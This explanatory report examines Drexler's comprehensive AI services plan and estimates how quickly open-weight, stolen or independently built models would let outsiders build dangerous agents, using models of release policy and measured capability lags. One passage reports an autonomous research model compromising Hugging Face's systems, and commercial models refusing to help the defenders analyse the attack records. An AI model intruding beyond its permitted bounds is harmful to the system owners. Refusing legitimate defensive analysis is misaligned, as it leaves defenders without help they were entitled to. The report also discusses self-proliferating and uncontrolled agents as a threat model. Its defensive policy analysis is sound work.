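# Open-weight AI models and the prospect of a period with AI services but no rogue agents

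## The plan to use AI services before rogue agents appear

Comprehensive AI services is a model of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might develop. Eric Drexler, an engineer known mainly for early work on nanotechnology, described it in a book-length 2019 report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In this model, AI that outperforms people at nearly every task arrives first as a large collection of services, each doing a limited job on request. Autonomous agents of similar ability come later. Drexler hoped people could use the services to make the world secure before rogue agents appeared, so that any agent acting outside anybody's control or serving someone who intends harm would face strong defenses from the start.

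The plan depends on a period when defenders have very capable AI services and nobody else has a comparable agent. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are the most visible of several things that could cut this period short. Competitors can also train their own models on a commercial model's answers, and thieves can copy the model itself. The question is whether restricting access to the best models could preserve such a period at all, and if so for how long.

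### Services and agents

An AI service performs a bounded task on request and then stops, while an agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) loosely defines services as tasks performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. In a summary with the same title, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) defines a service more tightly, as something that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time.

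Drexler's standard example is translation. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a London talk given the year before the report, Drexler (2018) described a translation system as a mathematical function that takes in one string of characters and outputs another. A better translator would draw on more knowledge, such as chemistry for a chemistry textbook, or history and human motives for a novel. Its understanding of the world might eventually exceed any person's, but it would still only translate, and Drexler saw no reason to call it an agent.

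The bounds matter because of an earlier argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Drexler's colleague at Oxford, that a system with almost any open-ended goal has reason to protect itself and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. A system that has to finish one job by a fixed time, with a fixed amount of computing, gains little from either. Drexler adds that when developers heavily optimize a component for a narrow job, they strip out whatever does not help with that job, and the result has "no spare time to daydream about world domination." Shah was not fully persuaded, pointing out that the usual worry concerns systems that keep learning or planning while in use, which a system with access to external memory might do even after its formal training has ended.

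In the 2018 talk, Drexler was inclined to call a system an "agent" if it plans, interacts with the world, and is best thought of as directed toward goals. This includes self-driving cars and many products that he was happy to count as services because their tasks have limits. He contrasted services with a more specific kind of agent, the "AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent", which is a single system with general abilities that can modify itself and is apt to pursue goals in the world at large. A program that spends hours repairing software on its own initiative is therefore an agent in the ordinary sense, but might still be a service in Drexler's sense.

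### Why services might come first

Drexler starts with AI research and development, which consists of tasks such as designing a network, choosing training settings and testing the result. If AI can take over human tasks piece by piece, it can take over these too. AI then improves AI at an increasing pace, although no single system rewrites itself. Eventually the collection of AI services includes one that builds new services on request. Because the collection can then add any skill it lacks, it is general in every practical sense, which is what "comprehensive" means here.

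Drexler argues that AI services would reach superintelligence before anyone could build a superintelligent agent. Any technique powerful enough to let an agent improve itself would also speed up ordinary AI development, and developers could use it for that without building an agent first.

Drexler argues that demand also favors services over a general agent. Buyers want things like a self-driving car, a spacecraft design or a proof, and they care about quality, cost and delay. He grants that scientific curiosity and old ambitions will lead some researchers to pursue a self-directed machine with humanlike abilities, but he argues that the stronger pressures of commerce and war do not in themselves require one. He also does not think a general agent would be simpler to build, because it would need all the services' combined abilities, plus the machinery for developing new ones, inside one opaque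 system. Developers would also lose some ordinary engineering safeguards, like testing parts separately or having one system criticize another. Drexler expected a self-modifying agent to need conceptual breakthroughs, whereas services can be developed step by step from existing methods.

Readers in 2019 disputed parts of this. Shah agreed that services would come first, since structured systems tend to be available sooner and to need less computing. But Shah took recent machine learning to show that a system trained as a whole eventually outperforms one assembled from parts. Shah therefore expected single agents to outperform collections of services at most tasks once someone could build them, and expected the incentive to build them to be strong. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report, liked the comparison with physical machines, in which people built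 the car, the crane and the gun separately, although evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body. But Alexander doubted that services would come first. If developers train general reasoners in simulated worlds, much as evolution shaped animals, agent-like drives might emerge early, and the developers might not notice.

Drexler writes that services "will (or readily could)" precede agents of the same level. The words in brackets turn a forecast into a statement about what people could arrange if they chose to. Section 32.2 of the report, which opens his argument about security, repeats this wording and gives no estimate of how long the interval between the two might be.

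### Unopposed preparation

That argument about security runs in four steps:

1. Very capable AI services can exist before comparable agents do.
2. People can put those services to work on defense.
3. Preparation that nobody opposes makes strong defenses possible.
4. Strong defenses can hold dangerous agents in check.

The preparation would be an enormous project. AI systems would play attackers and defenders in simulations to find every way a hostile agent might do damage. Before any such agent existed, governments or other builders would deploy the defenses that held up, using more than enough resources, and they would maintain surveillance and physical protection afterward. If this worked, people could live alongside superintelligent agents that do not share their values, though that further claim has its own difficulties.

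"Unopposed preparation" is Drexler's phrase, from the heading of section 32.4 and the summary of section 32. It presupposes a period in which AI services can do the protective work while no comparable agent exists outside the arrangement. This report calls that period the services-only window. Drexler does not use that term or say how long the period would last.

Drexler does not argue for it either. Under the heading, he writes instead that a civilization with superintelligent services could mobilize vast resources for its security, and that superintelligence gives overwhelming power only to a party that has it alone. These points bear on how strong the defenses could become, but they don't explain why rivals would do nothing while the defenses were being built. He presents the section as a sketch that raises more questions than it can explore, and lists the path from here to a secure world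 as one of them.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to debates on AI safety, raised this gap in the comments under Shah's summary. He asked why somebody would not build an agent by combining services, or use services to help design one, as soon as that became possible. Agents would then appear almost at the same time as the services, leaving no period with services but no agents. Shah replied on Drexler's behalf that such an agent would be little more capable than the services around it, so its builder would gain little. Dai answered that, in that case, Drexler would not have needed to plan a special defense against agents, because ordinary policing and military defense, aided by services, would be enough.

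Dai's best guess was that the delay depended on those missing conceptual breakthroughs. Shah gave a reason to think they were needed. The techniques of the time produced systems that optimized over limited periods, and it was unclear how to get a long-range planner out of them. Dai had a cruder design in mind, which would connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. Even a fully bounded planning service could return a plan with catastrophic steps. A person reading the plan could reject it, but somebody in a hurry to build an agent would leave that person out. Shah thought such dangers would be easier to spot because people can inspect the plan. He also accepted that the matter was a crux, and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

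A comment by Peter McCluskey in the same discussion comes closest to addressing the problem of open weights. McCluskey wrote that the plan depends on relatively responsible organizations developing comprehensive services well before anybody else can develop equally powerful AI. He found this plausible, but also one of the weakest parts of the analysis. He presumed that publicly available services would be too narrow for random people to combine into a general agent. Combining a self-driving car, a translation program, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover would not produce anything alarming. McCluskey admitted that he wanted better grounds for this than having looked for risks for a few minutes and found none.

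### What Drexler conceded

Drexler's report contains much of the case against a lasting period with AI services but no rogue agents. In section 12.10 he writes that systems able to provide superintelligent services could presumably also build the classic dangerous agent, so these services lower the barriers to making one. Because so many people want to create such an agent, he expects them to succeed "unless actively prevented." In section 14.4 he adds that such agents could threaten humanity's existence if not properly directed or constrained. A full range of services includes, by definition, building an agent with bad goals.

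Drexler also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that call on one another might together start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. People might also deliberately build adaptive systems with open-ended goals, which he says presents particularly difficult problems. His example, a program that maximizes money, is not far-fetched. Without a clear line, it is hard to write a rule that permits services and forbids agents.

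These concessions mean that the window cannot last naturally until some distant breakthrough, because the services themselves would help to end it. Drexler writes that a world with comprehensive services could supply agents too, "absent imposed constraints." Prolonging the window would therefore require someone to impose constraints on everyone who has the means to build an agent.

In 2023 Drexler revisited the report in light of large language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT. He had pictured specialized systems providing specialized services. Instead, a single general technology could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions, and developers adapted it to each job with further training or just instructions. Drexler thought the world still looked like one of AI services, but that developers might be able to build general agents more directly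 than he had supposed, and that people would probably do so even though services had reduced the agents' value. He accepted that language models showed how broad abilities could fit into one system, which weakened his argument from complexity considerably, though not decisively. He also noted that a language model can play the part of an agent with harmful aims if someone prompts it to.

This concession weakens the case for a period with AI services but no rogue agents more than any other. McCluskey argued that narrow services do not combine into an agent. That argument fails when a single general model underlies most of the services, because anyone who has the model already has the main component of an agent.

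### Weights and who holds them

Holding a modern AI model means having a copy of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, which takes a great deal of computing. Afterward, anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model, and can train it further for purposes the original developer never intended.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and customers send requests through an interface. The developer can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns of use, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and gives up all those powers over the copies. Users can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses anything, and nobody can recall it.

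In a 2019 table contrasting living things with engineered systems, Drexler had already noted that a new organism comes from birth and development, whereas a new instance of an AI system comes from downloading files. People pass on knowledge by teaching and imitation, while AI developers pass on abilities by copying models and parameters. He meant this as a reason to stop thinking of AI as a kind of creature, but it is also a reason to doubt that an ability will stay where it was first developed.

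The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. The public frontier counts only released models, since developers may have stronger ones they haven't released. Open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by months, and this lag limits how long a restriction on closed models alone could be effective.

### A conditional question

Drexler still defends the general picture in a retrospective essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026). He calls intelligence a resource rather than an entity, and reads the "agentic" products of the day as ways of organizing work on particular tasks, not as systems that pursue goals autonomously. In *Import AI 441* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, credits Drexler with sensing before ChatGPT that people would first meet truly powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather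 than as one inscrutable agent.

Agents are ordinary products in 2026. Clark titled that same issue of the newsletter "My agents are working. Are yours?" *What will be left for us to work on?*, an article on how AI spreads through working life, says that most of the influence language models have had on its authors' work came from coding agents. Drexler may be right that these products mostly do bounded jobs, but the bounds come from how people use them. A system that can choose its own steps through a long software project has much of what it would need to pursue some other goal for just as long.

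Frontier developers sell such agents to anyone who pays. So no services-only window is open, and there is no services regime, meaning a set of rules or agreements under which those developers would offer only bounded services. Even if every frontier developer joined such a regime and complied with it, there would still be outsiders, people and organizations that can build or run AI systems but are not bound by the regime. They could include a company in a country that never signed, a criminal group, or a hobbyist with rented computers. Could these outsiders end the window by building a comparable agent, and would the defenders have finished by then?

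## What determines how long the window lasts

How long defenders would have depends on two dates and one delay. Restricting access to frontier models can change only the delay.

### The sequencing gap and the lag

Let t_S be the date when frontier AI services become good enough for the protective work, and t_A the date when frontier models become good enough for somebody to build dangerous agents from them. Let the lag L be the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it.

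Suppose every frontier developer keeps to a services regime. Nobody inside the regime builds a dangerous agent at t_A, and outsiders can't build one until they have a model of that level, at t_A + L. The window opens at t_S and closes at t_A + L, so its length W is

W = (t_A − t_S) + L

The difference in brackets is the sequencing gap, the time from t_S to t_A. The formula is bookkeeping rather than a finding. With a lag of four months, it works out as follows:

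| Sequencing gap | Lag | Window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| +12 months | 4 months | 16 months |
| −12 months | 4 months | −8 months (never opens) |

In the last case, outsiders could have dangerous agents eight months before defenders have the services they need to prepare for them.

Restricting access, whether by guarding the weights or by not publishing them, affects only the lag, L. It can delay outsiders, but it doesn't make protective services arrive sooner. If the gap is −12 months, restrictions would have to more than triple L for the window to open at all. If the gap is +12 months, defenders would have a year even if outsiders got a copy of every frontier model on the day its developer finished it.

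If one general model underlies most services, as Drexler accepted in 2023, the gap may be close to zero and could easily be negative. A builder can turn a capable model into an agent with little more than a scaffold, which is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools and memory. A protective service, however, may need specialized data and long testing before anyone can rely on it.

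People can also try to widen the gap directly. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that even a small speed-up could make a risk-reducing ability arrive before the risky one it is meant to counter. Its suggestions include collecting training data for protective tasks, building scaffolds in advance and persuading companies to set aside computing power. One group can usually do this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous ability may require wide agreement. Forethought concedes that for the most profitable applications the gain may be only weeks or a few months, because market demand is already speeding up their development. But if the gap is zero and the lag is four months, gaining four months doubles the window. Drexler's Future of Humanity Institute report describes a similar approach, the early, selective building of defenses, as a case of what Bostrom calls "differential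 technology development."

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the interval between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer." She would lengthen it with limited delays to wide release and with better forecasts. Forecasts help because much defensive work doesn't need frontier AI. For example, governments can stockpile protective equipment or train power grid operators before t_S. But Toner is writing about people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

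Defenders also have to know that the period has begun. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), society's protective measures depend on how much time passes between a developer telling governments about a dangerous capability and malicious or irresponsible people getting it. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before telling anyone, those months count toward W but don't help most defenders.

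### Several routes at once

Besides using openly released models, outsiders can catch up by stealing a model's weights, distilling a closed model (training their own on its outputs), or developing an equally good model independently. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* adds self-proliferation, in which an AI system spreads copies of itself. Any one of these routes is enough, so the relevant L is the delay on the fastest one.

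Suppose independent development would take outsiders five months, distillation seven, open release nine and theft twelve. Then L is five months. Perfect security against theft would leave it at five. Even a complete stop to independent development would only raise it to seven, because distillation would then be fastest.

Independent development can be very fast. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organizations. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites an evaluation published on April 30 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. A second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It also completed the same simulated 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. The second developer was another frontier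 company, so a services regime might have bound it too, but restrictions on Mythos Preview would not have held it back if it had stayed outside the regime.

Smaller developers follow later, as the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models this process. The developer that spends the most on computing reaches a capability first. As training becomes more efficient, a developer with a moderate budget reaches it too, but by then the largest spender has moved further ahead. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A restriction can therefore delay a given capability, but it becomes harder to enforce as more people become able to build the model.

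Nobody knows these delays in advance, so it is more realistic to treat them as random. The simplest way is to give each route a constant hazard, meaning a fixed rate of success that doesn't depend on how long outsiders have been trying. A route with a rate of 0.5 a year takes two years on average. If the routes are independent, their rates add. Four such routes have a combined rate of 2 a year, so the first success comes after six months on average.

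Closing one of those four routes completely would raise the average wait from six months to eight. Closing a second would raise it to twelve, and closing a third to twenty-four. The early restrictions add the least time, so each is hard to justify by its own results.

### Whom a restriction delays

Restricting access to an AI model can also shut out people who would have used it for defense. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem.

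If a laboratory withholds a model that is useful for both attack and defense, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies or organized criminal groups, can look for a substitute. Defenders can too, but they are scattered across many organizations and often have fewer resources. Opportunistic attackers mostly can't, and use whatever is cheap and easy to get.

Each group that looks for a substitute finds one at a constant rate that combines theft, distillation, independent development and the other routes. Commey derives these rates from effort. Groups have higher rates if they value access more or are better at getting around restrictions, because they try harder or achieve more with the same effort. In the baseline, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders 0.70, so they wait an average of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

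Commey then totals the time each group can expect to have the capability, giving less weight to later years. For a group that finds substitutes at rate λ, with a yearly discount rate r, the total is λ/(r(λ + r)). This rises with λ, so withholding the model gives adversaries a larger total than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey calls this access inversion. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get about 73% of the total that immediate release would have given them, and defenders get about 67%.

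Immediate release would reverse that order, because it would add most for whoever was least likely to find a substitute. At the baseline rates, adversaries still have a 39% chance of lacking a substitute after one year, and defenders have a 50% chance. Release therefore adds more to the defenders' expected capability if both groups find the model equally useful. But different numbers can reverse this. In one of Commey's counterexamples, the model is five times as useful to adversaries, and release adds slightly more to their expected capability even though they find substitutes four times as fast as defenders. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full benefit of a release, since they had little prospect of finding a substitute.

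Commey illustrates the problem with a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. An autonomous agent compromised part of the company's systems. Commercial models refused to help the response team analyze the attack because the records contained real attack commands, so the team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. The main intruder was an internal OpenAI research model, which OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. Restrictions hindered the defenders here and did nothing to stop the attacker, but a single incident can't show how often that happens.

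Access inversion alone can't show whether release is better, because total harm matters as well as who gains most. In a simplified version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to capability, broad release may beat controlled access if adversaries find substitutes faster than a threshold rate. That threshold is rθ/(1 − θ), where r is the discount rate and θ is the advantage control would have if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the total discounted harm they could do with the AI model from the first day. If θ is one half, the threshold at the baseline discount rate is 0.35 a year, so control would be the better policy only if adversaries needed longer than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute.

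The threshold may not exist. If opportunistic misuse is severe, or if publishing weights that nobody can recall causes a large enough one-time loss, release is worse no matter how quickly adversaries find substitutes. Anyone who expects a rogue agent to be catastrophic will want to set this loss very high. But Commey attributes the loss to the decision to publish, and a rogue agent would do the same damage whether its builder had downloaded the weights, stolen them or trained a model from scratch.

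### The race to deploy

One policy in Commey's model comes close to Drexler's plan. The laboratory gives selected defenders the model early and publishes it later. Defenders gain a head start only if they deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let m be the defenders' deployment rate, s the adversaries' substitution rate and T the time until public release. The chance of success is

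m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)T))

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that defenders would beat the adversaries if there were no deadline. The expression in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the release date.

With m = 2 a year, so that deployment takes six months on average, and a release after half a year, defenders have about a 52% chance if s is 0.95. If s is 3, so that adversaries need four months on average, the chance is about 37%. The inputs are illustrative, as are all of Commey's baseline values. But they make it possible to compare a longer wait with faster work:

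| Deployment rate and time until public release | s = 0.95 a year | s = 3 a year |
|---|---|---|
| m = 2, half a year | 52% | 37% |
| m = 2, one year | 64% | 40% |
| m = 2, no public release | 68% | 40% |
| m = 4, half a year | 74% | 55% |

Against fast adversaries, even withholding the model forever adds only three percentage points. Doubling the speed of deployment adds eighteen.

In these calculations the sequencing gap is zero, because the model that helps defenders is the same one that adversaries want. If defenders instead got their services a year before frontier models were good enough for dangerous agents, and adversaries had nothing useful to acquire until then, the chance of finishing in time would rise from 40% to about 92% with m = 2, s = 3 and no public release. Developing defensive services first would therefore help far more than any restriction in the table.

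*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a similar head start as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a software flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit. A better model speeds up both sides, but the attacker still has fewer steps. When both sides' model improves from the level of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to that of Mythos Preview, the simulated attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender is hardly better off.

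Giving the new model only to defenders helps them by opening a capability gap between the two sides. Withholding it from both sides opens no gap and so does not help defenders. In the main case, the laboratory does best by giving defenders about 168 days of exclusive access. That figure depends on an assumed cost of delay and on estimated success rates. A panel of simulated experts, all run on one language model, estimated those rates from benchmark results.

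Landolt and colleagues also assume that the attacker stays one generation behind until the laboratory releases the model. Commey drops that assumption. At Commey's baseline rate, adversaries would have about a 35% chance of finding their own substitute within 168 days, and at a rate of 3 a year, about a 75% chance.

The same paper offers a partial check on the deployment rate. It cites an average of 63 days for software companies to fix a known flaw, or about 5.8 a year, well above Commey's baseline of 2.5. Some evidence also suggests that companies can keep up when AI finds many more flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that companies with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese companies without it, and took no longer to fix them. But Mosk couldn't observe whether users installed the fixes.

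Software patches are also only a small part of what Drexler proposed. Worldwide surveillance and physical protection would take far longer than 63 days. If the work took two years on average and the laboratory published the model after six months, defenders would have only about an 18% chance of finishing in time, even at Commey's slower substitution rate. The formula also treats defense as a single deployment. If several projects must all succeed, defenders have to wait for the slowest one, while adversaries need only their fastest route.

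### Which release policy does best

Commey compares four policies, weighing the benefits of wide use as well as the harm from attacks. The laboratory can keep access controlled, give defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish them at once with default safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions.

With the baseline inputs, the head start scores best, at −1.07 on the model's arbitrary welfare scale. Immediate release with safeguards is close behind at −1.11, followed by controlled access at −1.46 and minimally restricted release at −1.96. The best head start lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading this figure as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

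The ranking changes with the inputs. When there is little opportunistic misuse, minimally restricted release does best, because safeguards hinder legitimate work and there is little misuse to prevent. At moderate levels of misuse, safeguarded release does best, because safeguards still deter casual attackers even though sophisticated users can remove them. As misuse increases further, the head start does best. Controlled access does best only when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

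Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Safeguarded release ranked first in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed the ranges and rose to 32.3% when Commey widened them. The assumed benefits of open access affected the result at least as much as the speed of substitution did. The ranking is therefore weak evidence for any particular policy, and even weaker evidence about dangerous agents, because the model doesn't distinguish them from bounded services.

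### How far the assumptions hold

The routes to a substitute overlap in practice, although Commey assumes they are independent. One leak can supply many groups at once, and a developer may use distillation to produce the open-weight model that everyone else downloads. Suppose two routes each have a rate of 0.5 a year. If they are independent, the average wait until the first one opens is twelve months. If 0.3 of each rate comes from an event that opens both routes together, the combined rate is only 0.7, and the average wait is about seventeen months. Adding the rates of overlapping routes therefore makes the danger look more immediate than it is, and it also exaggerates the value of closing a route. Closing either one raises the average wait to twenty-four months, a gain of twelve months if the routes are independent but only about seven if they overlap.

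Defense can also help attackers. By comparing a program before and after a patch, attackers can find the flaw that the patch repairs and use it against anyone who hasn't yet installed the fix. Landolt and colleagues include this route in their game.

A constant hazard means that adversaries are as likely to succeed on the first day as on any later day. This may be reasonable for theft, which could happen at any time. It fits open release less well, since developers need time to train a model that catches up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, which looks more like a shrinking delay than a constant hazard.

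With a deployment rate of 2 a year and a six-month deadline, defenders succeed about 63% of the time if adversaries always take exactly six months to find a substitute. If adversaries instead find one at a random time, with a constant hazard and an average of six months, defenders succeed about 43% of the time. Assuming a constant hazard can therefore be too pessimistic about the first months. It can also be too optimistic about later ones, because falling costs make a substitute easier to obtain over time.

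The model also assumes that a group has either an adequate substitute or none, but real substitutes are often partial. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the latest frontier models on hacking tests. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights soon afterward. Even GPT-5.5, the closed model that matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, may have been only a partial substitute. Mosk reports that in an American government test of writing working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's strongest public model, scored 40.7.

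An outsider can end the window with a model weaker than the best in the world, as long as it is capable enough to make a dangerous agent possible. A model well behind the current frontier may already be that capable, if the frontier passed that level some time ago. L therefore has to be measured separately for each dangerous ability, from the date when a frontier model first had it.

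## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. If the sequencing gap is zero and outsiders have no faster route than open-weight models, the period with AI services but no rogue agents lasts only as long as this lag. The estimates differ partly because researchers test different abilities and partly because they count from different dates.

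### Two ways to measure a gap

On a graph of capability over time, closed and open-weight models form two rising lines. The horizontal gap between the lines is the number of days between the release of an open-weight model and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. The vertical gap is the difference between the best closed score and the best open-weight score on a single day.

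Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that it scored 337 on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis for comparing models over several years. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By December 3, this time lag, or horizontal gap, had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since Kimi's release. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, so the difference in scores, or vertical gap, was 31 points.

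The lag for that level of capability is fixed at 64 days. The 93 days are the age of the open-weight frontier on December 3. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) incorrectly gives 93 days as the time Kimi took to catch up. Outsiders who only needed to send the model requests waited 52 days, because Moonshot began selling access to it on October 23, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

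The 64-day lag is the shortest wait that K3.1 Pro's release ended. A new open-weight model passes many levels of capability at once, and closed models had reached the lower ones earlier. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 323 on June 9. Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, had only matched a closed model from late April, so unless another open-weight model reached 323 first, outsiders waited 148 days for K3.1 Pro. A dangerous ability might depend on any of these levels, so its lag could easily be twice the one in the headlines.

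Suppose closed models improve steadily, and a leading open-weight model comes out every four months, each time matching the closed models of two months earlier. Each release is the first open-weight model to reach the levels between its predecessor's score and its own. Closed models reached those levels between two and about six months earlier, or four months on average. The same history therefore gives a lag of two months if measured only on release days, and four months if averaged over all levels.

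The vertical gap varies much more. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model was three points behind on September 1, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). By late October the gap was 12 points, and *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reported Artificial Analysis's forecast that Kimi K3.1 Pro would cut it back to three. EconoTimes reported that it was 11 or 12 again by December 4. Closed developers had released several models in the meantime, though some of the movement may come from changes to the index's tests.

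The formula for the window should use the horizontal gap, because defenders need time. The vertical gap matters because it shows how much better the defenders' tools would be if they alone had the frontier model.

### General ability

Raschka's series runs from May 2024 to December 2026. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. These four lags average 90 days and show no steady trend. The leading American open-weight model at the end of 2026, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1. Chinese developers therefore have the shortest current lag, and an arrangement that bound only American companies would not change it.

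*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the research organization Epoch AI, describes a scale that combines nearly 40 benchmarks to avoid depending on any single test. The scale links the benchmarks so that harder tests can measure models that get nearly everything right on the easier ones. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

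In October 2025 Epoch AI measured the horizontal gap at every level of the index that both kinds of model had reached since January 2023. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the average vertical gap was 7 points. The gap varied a lot between models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. In mid-2024, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini, although on Raschka's index it was more than two months behind.

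Epoch measured the gap again the following spring with a different method. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found the most recent date when the closed frontier was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index. In late April, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159 and Kimi K2.6 about 152.

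The estimated gap depends on what counts as "not significantly better." Index scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When they instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average gap rose from four months to six. The 5% rule can count an open-weight model as caught up even when it is probably still behind, so six months is probably closer to a central estimate, and four months to a cautious one for planning defenses.

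The two Epoch studies do not show that the lag grew. They cover different periods with different methods, and four months is well within the earlier confidence interval.

American government testers have found longer lags. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the frontier, performing at a level close to GPT-5.

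CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had even odds of success, GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 14 to 1.

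Two months later CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on June 16. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, so the lag was about six months. CAISI did not give GLM-5.2 the abstract reasoning benchmark on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly, so the drop from eight months to six may come from the change in tests rather than from the models.

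### Hacking

Among dangerous abilities, researchers have measured the lag most carefully for hacking. For its July 2026 study, AISI gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. The easiest needed only a general technical background, and the hardest eight needed an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

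At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. Both gaps were shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025.

AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. The main one has about 20 machines, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the hacking frontier even when it was new. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was at least seven months behind on the simulated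 networks.

CAISI separately measured GLM-5.2's hacking ability and found the same four-month lag that AISI had found on short tasks. Epoch AI later found a longer lag using an index of hacking ability built from about fifteen benchmarks. Epoch AI says these mostly test whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. On October 16, its *Open-weight models* listed the top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, as six to seven months behind.

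The difference has at least two possible causes. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from February and earlier, before closed models' hacking ability jumped sharply in April. It warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would make the same jump. Time since release may also contribute. GLM-5.3 was out by late August, so if Epoch counted back from October, its figure includes some time after the model's release, which is also what raised Kimi K3.1 Pro's figure from 64 days to 93.

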